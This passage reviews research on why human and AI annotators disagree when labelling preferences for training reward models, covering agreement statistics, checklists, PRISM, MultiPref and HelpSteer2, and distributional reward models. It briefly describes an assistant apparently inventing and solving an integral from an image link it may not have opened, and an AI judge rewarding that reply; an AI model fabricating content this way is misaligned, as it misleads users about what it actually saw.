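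Agreement was similar for single scores (weighted κ = 0.48) and choices (0.43). Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence that people compare responses more reliably than they score them, although developers usually collect choices because they believe this.

The labels did change with the question format. The researchers compared the response each student's scores favoured with that student's direct choice. The two matched on 60% of items, counting "neither" as an answer, while the direct choices of two different students matched on 59%. Most of the mismatches involved a tie. A student's scores and direct choice favoured opposite responses on only 12% of items, compared with 19% for the direct choices of two different students. So the format mostly affected whether students saw a difference, and less often which response they preferred.

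Dsouza and Kovatchev also looked at where the students disagreed. They called an item ambiguous if its two labels were at least three points apart, which was true of about 10% of items when students gave scores and 13% when they made choices. The overlap between the two sets of ambiguous items was 0.25, on a scale where 1 means the sets are identical. Unrelated sets of about this size would overlap by roughly 0.11 to 0.15. The researchers conclude that how hard annotation is depends more on how the task is designed than on the item.

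That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. With only two labels per item, one careless click can make an item look ambiguous. The students never repeated a round in the same format, so ordinary inconsistency could account for much of the difference between the lists.

The same study collected labels from language models with at most 8 billion parameters, mainly by testing which response was more predictable to each model. The paired models agreed far more than the students did, with a κ of 0.75 or higher, but in three of the five pairs one model was a further-trained version of the other. The items the models disagreed on were almost entirely different from those the students disagreed on, with an overlap below 0.07. This is partly because models that seldom disagree leave few items to compare. The models were all released by 2024 and are small by current standards. In a 2026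 legal study described below, four much larger models from different developers agreed almost perfectly on one question and only modestly on another, which suggests that the question matters as much as the type of annotator.

### Splitting a judgement into checks

A project can also replace one overall judgement with several yes/no questions. *SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), a paper on reward models for generated video, cites two earlier projects in support. VisionReward's annotators answered yes/no checklists and agreed about 89% of the time. VideoScore's annotators rated videos on a multi-level scale, and in one trial their κ was below 0.1.

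The contrast is smaller than it looks because the 89% is raw agreement. It would correspond to a κ of 0.78 if the answers split evenly between "yes" and "no", but only 0.39 if they split nine to one. On a rating scale, κ also depends on whether scores of 3 and 4 count as a full disagreement. The students who scored responses from 1 to 5 had a weighted κ of 0.48, but they gave the same score only 36% of the time. Their unweighted κ would be about 0.2.

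Lian and colleagues ran a better comparison themselves, with the same five annotators using both methods. The annotators agreed 77% of the time (κ = 0.49) when judging single videos as pass or fail, and 55% of the time (κ = 0.35) when comparing two videos. However, the comparison task seems to have offered more answers, which gave annotators more ways to disagree. Its figures imply a chance level of about 30%, which is impossible with only three options, so annotators probably had at least four, perhaps including two kinds of tie.

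Pass/fail labelling also leaves out the hardest comparisons. Two videos that both pass count as equal, even if everyone would prefer one of them. Judging from the agreement figures, about 55% of randomly chosen pairs would get the same verdict on both videos, so the labels would not rank them. Lian and colleagues accept this and build training pairs by matching any video that passed with any that failed, even when the two came from different prompts.

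Checks leave another decision open, because somebody has to combine the answers. Here is a checklist for the two responses about eggs:

| Check | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the boiling times | Yes | Yes |
| Explains when to start the clock | No | Yes |
| Has fewer than 20 words | Yes | No |

Anna and Ben will agree on every answer in the table. To get a preference label, the developer can give each check a weight and add up the weights of the checks that a response passes:

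- score of A = w_times + w_brevity
- score of B = w_times + w_clock

Both responses give the times, so that weight cancels out, and A wins exactly when w_brevity is greater than w_clock. Anna and Ben disagreed about this same question of which should count for more. Annotators making an overall judgement each settle it privately for every pair, whereas with a checklist, whoever sets the weights settles it once for the whole dataset.

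Lian and colleagues report that VisionReward learned its weights from comparisons, using the Bradley-Terry formula. This brings the overall judgement back in at a later stage. It is still an improvement, because anyone can read the weights and object to them, which they can't do with a judgement inside an annotator's head. But fixed weights give brevity the same importance in an answer about eggs as in one about tax law, which a human annotator probably wouldn't do.

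### Putting the criteria in order

A developer can avoid numerical weights by ranking the criteria. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) did this in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* to create preference labels without asking anyone which response was better. They began with 100 expert-written questions on criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. Four language models answered each question from six sets of ten passages. Only three of the sets contained the passage with the answer.

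An AI judge then assessed the 2,400 responses one at a time. It recorded whether each response attempted an answer or abstained, and whether an attempted answer was faithful (supported by the passages), correct and complete. A fixed rule turned these assessments into preferences. When the passages contained the answer, attempting an answer beat abstaining. If both responses attempted one, they were compared on faithfulness, then correctness, then completeness, and the first difference decided the winner. When the passages didn't contain the answer, abstaining beat answering and the other criteria didn't count. Of 3,600 comparisons, 1,220 produced a winner, and the researchers discarded the rest as ties.

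To test the labels, Franzone and colleagues repeated the assessments with three other AI judges and applied the same rule. The winner stayed the same in 91.7% of the pairs and reversed in only 1.2%. The other 7% presumably became ties. These labels were much more stable than the human preference labels in the earlier projects, but most of the pairs were very easy to judge. In 957 of the 1,220 pairs, one response attempted an answer and the other abstained, and the judges hardly ever disagreed about which was which.

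| Criterion | Agreement between AI judges | Fleiss' κ |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted or abstained | 99.9% | 0.998 |
| Faithful to the passages | 84.3% | 0.379 |
| Correct | 94.2% | 0.771 |
| Complete | 91.5% | 0.722 |

The winner stayed the same in 99.8% of the pairs where the choice depended on whether to answer. These stable pairs account for about 955 of the 1,119 in total. Among the other 263 pairs, the winner stayed the same in 164, or 62%. The 62% figure is more relevant to general preference projects, which mostly compare two attempted answers.

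The low κ for faithfulness is partly due to uneven categories, since 86% of the attempted answers counted as fully supported. But this disagreement has extra influence because faithfulness comes before correctness and completeness, on which the judges agreed more. If one judge notices a small unsupported claim in a response and another doesn't, the first judge's labels may decide the pair before correctness is considered.

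The order is also a value judgement, and lawyers might disagree about it. It ranks an answer that stays within the passages but reaches the wrong legal conclusion above one that reaches the right conclusion but adds an unsupported side remark. Franzone and colleagues describe their order as one option among several and acknowledge that no legal experts have validated the labels. Agreement among AI judges can't show that the order is right, because the researchers applied the same order to every judge's assessments.

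A reward model can learn the wrong lesson even from stable labels. When the passages contained the answer, winning attempted answers averaged 94 tokens and losing refusals 11. When they didn't, winning refusals averaged 12 tokens and losing answers 104. Length therefore distinguished the winner from the loser in most pairs, although the longer response won in the first case and the shorter one in the second. Ministral-8B, a small open model, ranked 59.3% of test pairs correctly before training and 61.9% after training on these labels. When the researchers rewrote refusals and rejected answers to even out the lengths, the figure rose to 81.8%. They had rewritten test pairs in the same way, so familiarity with the new style may explain part of the gain.

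### What written principles leave open

Even a long list of principles may not determine which response is better. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, measured how often this happens. They had GPT-4o decide, separately for each of 21 principles such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty", which of two responses followed it better, if either did. They call the result consensus if at least one principle favours a response and none favours the other, conflict if the principles favour different responses, and indifference if none favours either. An example of conflict is a user with a headache, for whom "Take an aspirin" may be the more helpful reply, while "See a doctor" better follows a principle of referring people to experts.

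The principles conflicted in 15–20% of pairs in two sets of safety-related preference labels, PKU-SafeRLHF and the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. In these cases, a label shows which principle the annotator put first. The HH-RLHF annotators tended to put rejecting conspiracy theories and avoiding racism and sexism ahead of being helpful or protecting free speech, but no principle came first every time.

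Where there was a consensus, the human labels went against it in 28.9% of HH-RLHF pairs and 14.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF pairs. Buyl and colleagues call such choices arbitrary, which is too strong because the annotators weren't working from these principles, which the researchers applied to finished datasets. A consensus can also rest on a single principle when the other 20 favor neither response.

It also depends on how GPT-4o interprets the principles. When the researchers asked other AI models for their overall preference on the HH-RLHF pairs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet went against the consensus in 9.3% of cases and DeepSeek-V3 in 15.6%. GPT-4o did so in fewer than 1%, as expected when a model is compared with itself. Some of the cases where humans went against the consensus may therefore be reasonable disagreements with GPT-4o. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may interpret the principles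 differently.

Buyl and colleagues explain why it is difficult to remove this discretion by writing more principles or better ones. Extra principles cover pairs for which the old ones favored neither response, but they also create new conflicts. Making a principle more specific removes conflicts but leaves more pairs that no principle covers.

A single principle can leave room for discretion too. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) compares the principles in Constitutional AI to laws. An AI annotator told to "minimize harm" could count only physical injury, or emotional and reputational harm as well, and it might switch between these readings from one pair to the next. Courts limit the same problem with precedents, rules about which law takes priority and conventions for reading statutes, but the researchers point out that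 AI annotators usually have nothing comparable.

He and colleagues tried two remedies borrowed from law. The first was to rewrite rules on which a panel of interpreters disagreed, and the second was to keep the rules but add instructions to the prompt on how to interpret them. Both made the panel's judgements significantly more consistent on 5,000 scenarios from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. As in the hate-speech experiment, consistency shows only that the interpreters adopted the same reading. A rewritten rule that led them all to choose the longer answer about eggs would count as a success on this measure, even if most users wanted the shorter one.

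## Why annotators prefer different responses

Annotators may prefer different responses because some of them misread the responses or because they want different things. A rule that makes everyone choose the shorter response corrects a mistake in the first case, but replaces the annotators' views with the developer's in the second. Agreement figures can't distinguish the two cases, so someone has to read the disputed pairs.

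In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined why annotators disagreed in two public datasets. They concluded that most disagreements came from individual taste or different readings of the prompt, and only a minority from annotator error.

### Individual labels from two datasets

Public preference datasets usually include only one label per pair, even when several people judged it, so outsiders can't see who disagreed. Zhang and colleagues released the individual labels for MultiPref and HelpSteer2, with help from the datasets' creators.

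MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses. Four annotators compared each pair and judged one response slightly better, significantly better, or tied with the other. The 189 annotators came from Prolific, a site for recruiting study participants. HelpSteer2, from NVIDIA, has about 12,000 pairs. Three to five crowdworkers, from a pool of roughly 1,000 in the US, scored each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. The researchers counted a one-point difference between an annotator's two scores as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one. They also restored the pairs NVIDIA had excluded because annotators disagreed too much.

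A pair "diverges", in their definition, if annotators prefer opposite responses and at least one of them has a significant preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs diverge in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The weighted κ, with nothing filtered out, is 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. (The unfiltered 0.489 for HelpSteer2-Preference comes from later labels, for which annotators compared the responses directly.)

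How often annotators disagree depends on how many people judge each pair. Suppose every annotator picks the wrong response on 12% of pairs, at random. Two annotators will then disagree on 21% of pairs, four on 40% and ten on 72%. Random errors could therefore produce a figure like MultiPref's 39% even if all the annotators had the same tastes.

Annotators also split on some pairs because the two responses are close in quality. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) argues that agreement depends heavily on the size of this quality gap. Requiring one significant preference removes some of these close pairs but not all. In the test data that Zhang and colleagues used for their reward models, annotators significantly preferred opposite responses in 74 of 178 diverging pairs from MultiPref and 69 of 147 from HelpSteer2. These pairs make up about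 15% and 12% of all the test pairs, well below the headline figures.

### Ten causes of disagreement

The researchers listed causes of disagreement while reading 100 diverging pairs from each dataset. Three of the researchers then coded 50 new pairs from each.

| Class | Cause | Example prompt | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | Several valid readings of the prompt | Pretend to be a PostgreSQL server | 20% | 22% |
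| Style | Length and detail | Is a gold or silver necklace the better gift? | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | Compare two kinds of Chinese hot pot | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | A recipe for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | What is Schrödinger's cat? | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal | Safety | Acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet | 16% | 0% |
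| Refusal | Limits of what the model can do | A sum in garbled spelling | 4% | 4% |
| Refusal | Complying or refusing | Design a game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal | Two different refusals | A question that assumes Latinos are privileged | 20% | 0% |
| Error | False claims and broken output | Find a generator of a group of integers | 14% | 24% |

Each column adds up to about 160% because disagreement over a pair could have several causes. Length is the most common cause in both datasets. People can favour longer responses on average and still disagree about length in individual pairs, so length can be both a source of bias and a matter of taste in the same dataset.

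Safety and competing refusals account for many disagreements in MultiPref but none in HelpSteer2, probably because their prompts differ. MultiPref includes some prompts from the harmlessness part of Anthropic's data, where crowdworkers were trying to provoke the model. Any such list of causes therefore depends on the prompts as well as the annotators.

The shares are rough. The coders' κ, which counted only identical sets of causes as agreement, was 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. A statistic that counts overlapping sets as partial agreement was 0.68 and 0.62. The samples are also small. If each share comes from 50 pairs, as the mostly even-numbered percentages suggest, the 95% interval for the share of errors runs from about 7% to 26% in MultiPref and from 14% to 37% in HelpSteer2.

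A more serious problem is that Zhang and colleagues coded only the pairs on which annotators disagreed. Almost any two responses differ in length or format, including pairs on which all annotators agree. Without the same coding for those pairs, we can't tell how often a difference in length caused the disagreement and how often it was just present. The researchers also didn't ask the annotators for their reasons, so the claim that factors such as length, complexity and unclear prompts influenced over 75% of disagreements is the researchers' own interpretation of the pairs.

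Some independent evidence counts against carelessness as the main explanation. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) used mouse tracking to record which parts of the prompt and responses annotators read. If skimming caused most disagreements, annotators who read less of a response should have disagreed more, but the study found no such link. Annotators tended to agree more when they re-read text and less when they took long, looping paths through it. They may loop because a choice is hard, so the traces don't show whether the hard choices had right answers.

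### Two disputed pairs

In a MultiPref pair about choosing between gold and silver necklaces, one response lists factors such as style and personal preference in 356 words. The other says in 53 words that the choice depends on the recipient's taste. Neither recommends gold or silver in its opening. An annotator who wants help thinking the choice through may prefer the longer response, while one who expected a quick answer may find it tiresome.

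A guideline can easily settle this disagreement, but the developer loses information about what users want and avoids no obvious harm in return. NVIDIA's later convention of preferring the shorter response in a tie would settle it if annotators saw the two responses as otherwise equal, and a firmer rule could tell them to prefer brevity for any question that offers two options. Suppose that 60% of users, and the same share of annotators, prefer the list. Two annotators who follow their own taste would agree 52% of the time. Under the firmer rule they would agree nearly always, but the reward model would learn to favour the response that most users like less.

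The second pair answers a MultiPref user who asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response says that physical discipline isn't an acceptable way to correct a pet's behaviour. The other lists methods that it calls acceptable. Annotators may disagree about ethics, about whether such discipline works, or about whether a chatbot should correct its users.

A guideline such as "prefer responses that don't recommend hurting animals" could settle most of this disagreement. It would need more detail to cover a response that lists only mild measures, such as holding a dog back on a lead. The labels would also no longer reflect what annotators think about discipline. That loss matters less here than in the necklace pair, because the developer, rather than a poll of annotators, decides how its product should behave.

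Other disagreements arise because the item lacks information that no rule can supply. In one HelpSteer2 example, a user asks the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server (a database program). In one response, the model describes itself as robust and scalable, while in the other it displays a command prompt and waits. The user may have wanted either. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) uses the term "impossibility" for items that don't contain enough information to determine the label, and recommends changing or removing them. Adding a line about the user's goal would probably end the disagreement without favouring anyone's taste.

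### Reward models pick a side

To see what a reward model learns when annotators disagree, Zhang and colleagues trained versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a 2024 Meta model, on each dataset. One version learned from the majority label for each pair of responses, and another learned from every individual label. The table shows the average probability, under the Bradley-Terry formula, that the response the model scored higher would be preferred. A value of 50% would mean that the model scored both responses equally.

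| Test pairs | MultiPref, combined | MultiPref, individual | HelpSteer2, combined | HelpSteer2, individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody opposes the majority's choice | 79% | 67% | 75% | 72% |
| Most annotators see a tie | 66% | 58% | 67% | 63% |
| Diverging | 80% | 66% | 72% | 68% |
| Strong preferences on both sides | 82% | 69% | 73% | 69% |

The models' outputs favored one response about as strongly when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. Combining the annotators' votes into a single label can explain this, because a three-to-one vote then produces the same label as a unanimous one.

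Training on individual labels made the models less confident about all pairs, including those on which people agreed. The labels should have helped, because the formula can represent divided opinion on a pair. Three labels for A and one for B pull the predicted chance that A is preferred towards 75%, and a two-two split pulls it towards 50%. Perhaps the models relied on features that people prefer on average, such as length or detail, and so couldn't recognise the pairs where people disagree about those features.

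*Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) found a related weakness in an older reward model based on DeBERTa-V3. Three annotators estimated, for 150 pairs, how many people out of ten would prefer each response. The reward model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.80 when the prompt had a single correct answer, but only at 0.57 when several answers could be correct. The test was small and relied on three people's guesses about what others would prefer.

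### Predicting a spread of scores

Even a perfectly trained Bradley-Terry model gives two responses equal scores both when all annotators find them equally good and when half strongly prefer one and half strongly prefer the other. To tell these cases apart, a reward model has to predict how much people's scores vary.

Zhang and colleagues built one that gives each response a mean score μ and a standard deviation s, and treats annotators' scores as draws from a normal distribution. The difference between the scores of two responses then also has a normal distribution:

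- mean: μ_A − μ_B
- variance: s_A² + s_B² − 2ρ s_A s_B

The correlation ρ accounts for annotators judging similar responses similarly. During training, the researchers set it according to the share of annotators who called the pair a tie. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. Training adjusts μ and s so that the predicted share of each label is close to the share of annotators who gave it.

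Here are the predictions for two pairs whose responses have equal means, assuming no correlation:

| Label | Similar reactions (s = 0.25 for both) | Divided reactions (s = 1.5 for both) |
|---|---|---|
| A significantly better | 0% | 24% |
| A slightly better | 8% | 17% |
| Tie | 84% | 19% |
| B slightly better | 8% | 17% |
| B significantly better | 0% | 24% |

A standard reward model would give both pairs a score difference of zero. The model that also predicts a spread can flag the second pair as likely to divide people, because that pair's standard deviations are large compared with the difference between its means. For HelpSteer2, the researchers also trained a model that predicts how likely a response is to receive each score from 1 to 5. It flags responses likely to receive extreme scores.

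The researchers measured detection with AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen contested pair above a randomly chosen agreed one. Guessing scores 0.5, and standard reward models scored 0.44 to 0.49 when small score differences were treated as the sign of disagreement. The model with a spread reached 0.615 on MultiPref, and the model of individual scores reached 0.648 on HelpSteer2, each about 0.16 better than a standard model. Accuracy at predicting annotators' choices hardly changed on MultiPref (0.664, compared with 0.663) and fell slightly on HelpSteer2 (0.659, compared with 0.683 for the best standard model).

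So the extra output reduces accuracy only slightly, but the detector is still weak. At 0.648, it ranks an agreed pair above a contested one about 35% of the time. A developer could use it to choose which pairs get more human labels, but deleting every pair it flagged would also remove many agreed pairs.

Padmakumar and colleagues kept the single score but changed the training target. They had Llama-3 70B judge each training pair ten times and used the split to set a margin m, which is 0 for a 5–5 split, 0.6 for 8–2 and 1 for 10–0. The penalty becomes −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m), where σ is again the Bradley-Terry curve, so the more the judgements agree, the wider the score difference needed for the same penalty. The correlation with estimated human preferences rose from 0.57 to 0.63 for prompts with several correct answers and stayed at 0.80 for the others.

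This method assumes that the variation in a language model's answers resembles the variation between people. Dsouza and Kovatchev's results cast doubt on this, because their small models disagreed on almost entirely different items than students did.

Some of the more recent reward models that predict distributions do not address cases where annotators prefer different responses. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) treats disagreement as legitimate when one annotator rates two responses "good" and "normal" and another rates them "good" and "bad". Both annotators prefer the first response and differ only in how they rate the second. The paper's model represents uncertainty about quality, but it is designed to capture disagreement that doesn't change which response is preferred.

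### AI judges also pick winners

Developers often compare finished assistants by asking a language model to judge their responses. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a standard judging prompt that allows ties. On MultiPref, the judge picked a winner in 73% of pairs where annotators agreed on the better response and 74% of pairs where they disagreed. It picked a winner in only 43% of the pairs that most annotators called a tie, so it could detect similar quality but not divided opinion. On HelpSteer2, it picked a winner somewhat less often when annotators disagreed (57%) than when they agreed (65%).

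Developers make a mistake when they treat one judge's verdict on a contested pair as the view of all users, and the problem is worse if the judge consistently takes the same side. Picking a winner is not itself a fault, since every human annotator with a preference does the same.

In the diverging pairs where one response complied with a request and the other refused, the judge favoured the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. Between two refusals, it favoured the one that encouraged the user to seek professional help 77% of the time. A refusal that plainly said the model could not comply at all lost 71% of the time. On unclear prompts from another dataset, responses that covered several readings averaged 8.5 out of 10, and responses that asked for clarification averaged 6.9.

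The researchers then used their distributional model to search WildBench, a collection of real user requests that developers use to compare assistants. Among the 50 prompts it ranked as most divisive, 21 involved a choice between complying and refusing, and WildBench's AI judge preferred the complying response every time. Another eight had unclear prompts. In six of these, one assistant asked for clarification, and the judge preferred the other assistant's response in five of the six.

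One of the most divisive prompts gave a web link to a picture of an integral and asked for a solution. GPT-4-Turbo replied that it couldn't view images and asked the user to type out the formula. The judge gave this reply 3 points. It gave 8 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which thanked the user for the image, stated an integral and began solving it. If Claude couldn't open the link either, the judge rewarded an invented problem. Some apparent differences in taste between judges and people may therefore be mistakes by the judge. These experiments used models from 2024, and newer judges may do better.

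### People with different values

Many of the disagreements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 concern length and layout. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) looked for disagreement about values when they built PRISM, the dataset with the question about South Africa's president. For their paper, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, they recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including samples meant to match the census in the UK and the US. The participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models in late 2023.

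The researchers asked each participant for six conversations: two on any subject, two on something important to them, and two on something controversial in their community. Up to four models answered the opening message. The participant rated each answer by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the researchers recorded as a number from 1 to 100 without displaying it. Participants had no guidelines on what makes a good answer, so the labels are descriptive. The researchers also told the models to stay within 50 words, which limits the effect of the most common cause of disagreement in the other datasets.

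Participants from different backgrounds sometimes asked practically the same question. Seven religious and seven irreligious people, for example, asked whether God exists. Kirk and colleagues found that people's preferences differed even when their prompts matched. The ranking of the models also changed with the people and the subject. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 dropped four places among US participants, and Mistral 7B rose seven among participants in Africa. Zephyr 7B did well in conversations about controversies and poorly in unguided ones, and Claude 2 did the reverse.

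These shifts have several causes. Participants chose their own subjects, so a model may rank lower in one country because people there asked harder questions. Rankings based on only 100 people were also noisy. Some of the variation is within individuals. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that a typical PRISM participant gave clearly different scores to more than half of the similar prompts they rated.

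The researchers conclude that no single model satisfies everyone. In the US sample, even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of getting the highest rating when it appeared beside three random rivals. This figure makes annotators look more divided than they are, because four models were competing for the top rating. If the three rivals are equally strong and the Bradley-Terry formula holds, a model that comes first 45% of the time among four would win 71% of two-way comparisons, with the other 29% still going to its rival.

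Who supplies the labels can matter as much as how many people supply them. Kirk and colleagues simulated random panels that each chose a favourite model, then checked how other people had rated that model. Panels of 100 US men made worse choices for the US sample as a whole than representative panels of 100 did. Panels of 100 white people appeared to make slightly better choices for the sample as a whole but worse ones for its non-white members, a loss that the average rating alone would not have shown.

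Labels can reveal differences in values only if the responses differ in ways that matter to those values. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that the answers of many leading models vary much less than people's preferences do. An annotator choosing between two answers with the same outlook can't express a preference for another one, so a low rate of disagreement may only reflect how similar the responses were. To address this, the researchers generated more varied responses and built a multilingual dataset in which several people judge responses to the same prompt and explain their choices. Standard training methods learned diverse preferences better from the more varied responses.

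### What a forced choice hides

Suppose one annotator finds responses A and B acceptable but slightly prefers A, while another finds A acceptable and B offensive. If the form asks only which response is better, both choose A. A reward model trained on such labels can't learn that the annotators disagreed about whether B was acceptable.

In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead asked participants which responses were acceptable. They used a language model to turn subjects from Malaysian forums and social media, such as religion, language and workplace conflicts, into prompts. The paper uses the date of Malaysia's independence to show how more than one response can be acceptable. A chatbot could answer 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. Three participants judged three responses to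 each prompt, marking each as acceptable or not and giving a short reason. In the instructions, the researchers told them that there was no single correct answer.

Participants accepted more than one response in 70% of their 321 judgements. For 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two responses were each acceptable to two or more of the three participants. A rule that keeps only the most accepted response would drop the other acceptable ones. For example, all three participants accepted practical advice about a village proverb, and two also accepted a response that explained the proverb as a gentle invitation.

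The 79% mostly reflects how often participants clicked "acceptable", which was for 625 of 963 responses, or 65%. If each rating independently had a 65% chance of being "acceptable", at least two of three participants would accept a given response 72% of the time, and about 80% of prompts would have two or more such responses. The result doesn't require a cultural explanation. The participants' written reasons are better evidence that some responses appealed to people with different outlooks, but the researchers chose the paper's examples as illustrations.

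The study is also very small, as only 20 people remained in the final sample, with a single person in some of the older age groups. The researchers assigned prompts at random rather than matching them to people with relevant backgrounds. Chua and colleagues present the study as a demonstration that the problem can occur, not as an estimate of how common it is in Malaysia.

Their argument against choosing a single winner applies only partly to reward models, which score every response rather than keeping only one. Two responses that win equally often can get nearly equal scores. Acceptability labels also lose information, because an annotator who accepts two responses may still much prefer one. Asking annotators both which response is better and whether each is acceptable would record the difference between the two annotators above.

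### When a developer should overrule disagreement

Annotators sometimes disagree because some of them are wrong. In one HelpSteer2 example, a user asked for an efficient way to find a generator of a group of integers and got two poor answers. One suggested Pollard's rho algorithm, which factors numbers and could help with one step at most, and the other suggested the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which lists primes. An annotator who didn't know the mathematics would have to choose the answer that sounded more convincing. It would be a mistake to record a split vote on this pair as a diversity of views, and the remedy is to use an annotator who knows the subject.

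Majorities can miss errors too. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) compared people's overall scores for responses with the faults they had marked. Factual errors and inconsistencies lowered the overall score much less than other faults did. A developer who cares about accuracy therefore has good reason to ask annotators about it separately and to give it more weight than they do.

A developer may also legitimately choose one standard where no answer is factually right. A chatbot that gives medical advice to one user and refuses it to the next, depending on which annotators happened to judge similar pairs, would be hard to trust or check. Users can at least object to a written policy. Zhang and colleagues accept this argument, and they criticise AI judges partly for penalising assistants trained to follow a consistent policy, such as refusing whenever some users would consider a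 request unsafe. Kirk and colleagues, whose dataset was designed to record differences in preference, also ask whether every preference deserves weight, giving the example of people who want human-like chatbots despite evidence of harm.

The case for a single standard is strongest for safety and accuracy, where giving some users what they want could hurt them or others. It is weak for choices such as how long an answer about necklaces should be. Disagreeing with the chosen standard doesn't make someone a bad annotator. *Data Annotation as Measurement* recommends retraining or removing annotators who fail to follow instructions, and treats labels that depend on personal values as a separate problem. A project that keeps each annotator's labels can apply its own standard and still check later whether it was correcting mistakes or overriding a minority's preferences.

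## Whether the same person gives the same label twice

If 60 of 100 annotators choose response A and 40 choose response B, each group may firmly prefer its choice, or all 100 may lean slightly towards A and each choose it 60% of the time. In either case, two randomly chosen annotators agree about 52% of the time, and a reward model would learn the same score difference.

Asking annotators the same question again a few days later helps show whether their preferences are firm or only slight. Those with firm preferences all repeat their choice, while only 52% of those with a slight leaning do. Training a second reward model for the people who chose B makes sense if their preference is firm, but not if most of them would choose A when asked again.

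Few preference datasets can be used to check whether a person gives the same label twice, because annotators seldom see the same item again. Some consistency studies avoid repeats on purpose. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) gave each pair to one annotator in one order and to a different annotator in the reverse order, so that nobody could rely on memory. The inconsistency it measured therefore includes disagreement between people.

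### Answers without opinions

Survey researchers have met this problem too. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to the same political questions, asked months apart, correlated only weakly on several issues. Many respondents apparently had no opinion and answered anyway, giving what researchers call non-attitudes.

In 1995, the psychologist Paul Slovic described constructed preferences, which are judgements that people put together when asked, using whatever considerations come to mind. For example, people may choose A over B but give B the higher score, or react differently to "90% survival" and "10% mortality".

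Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply both ideas to preference labels in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They think annotators probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better, but expect more problems with ambiguous questions and questions about values. They would remove non-attitudes from the training data or give them less weight, but they think constructed preferences can still be useful. An annotator who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, which a reward model can learn. That annotator would give the same answer twice only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), so inconsistency alone doesn't prove the annotator has no preference.

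Non-attitudes add only noise if annotators without a view choose at random, but they add bias if something irrelevant, such as the length of a response, influences the choice.

### Similar items with different scores

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets, PRISM and *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026). In PRISM, participants rated chatbot answers from 1 to 100. In *PluriHarms*, 100 people used their own values to rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. *PluriHarms* contains no responses to the prompts, so its ratings are not preference labels.

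Ghafouri and colleagues measured how similar two prompts were by turning each into a list of numbers and comparing the lists, with 1 meaning identical. They paired similar prompts that the same person had rated and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of the changes in a person's scores.

| Dataset | Similarity required | Pairs | Inconsistent pairs |
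|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 0.9 | 683 | 136 (19.9%) |
| PluriHarms | 0.7 | 673 | 240 (35.7%) |

Neither percentage measures how often people change their minds about the same item. Of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical responses. In the other 71, participants gave different scores to responses that differed at least slightly, and the dataset was designed to record such differences.

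A robustness check in the same paper counts 43,933 PRISM pairs at the same threshold, 54.9% of them inconsistent. The paper doesn't explain why this set is so much larger. The claim that a typical participant was inconsistent on more than half of similar prompts (56.4%) may come from this larger set. PRISM participants rated up to four models' answers to each opening prompt. If the larger set compares those answers with one another, much of the "inconsistency" is participants preferring one model's answer to another's.

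### The 44 exact repeats

For a cleaner test, the researchers kept only cases in which the same person had rated the same response from the same model to the same prompt more than once. This left 44 cases, in which the scores differed by 15 to 90 points, with an average of 35. They sorted the cases by the most plausible reason for the change.

| Classification | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
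| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | "Hello", answered with a greeting and an offer to help | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeats the user's words | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing with a user's political statement | 63, 85 |

They chose "non-attitude" when they couldn't think of a preference that would explain the change. "Constructed preference" meant there were several reasonable ways to judge the response. The answer about Kanye West, for instance, could seem balanced or evasive. A "measurement artefact" was a rating that suggested the participant hadn't read the response or had misunderstood the task.

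We can't tell from these cases how common unstable ratings are, because the researchers selected them for being unstable. The researchers don't report how many exact repeats received similar scores. Anywhere from none to all of the 547 consistent PRISM pairs could have been exact repeats, so the share of exact repeats with unstable ratings could be anywhere from 7% to 100%.

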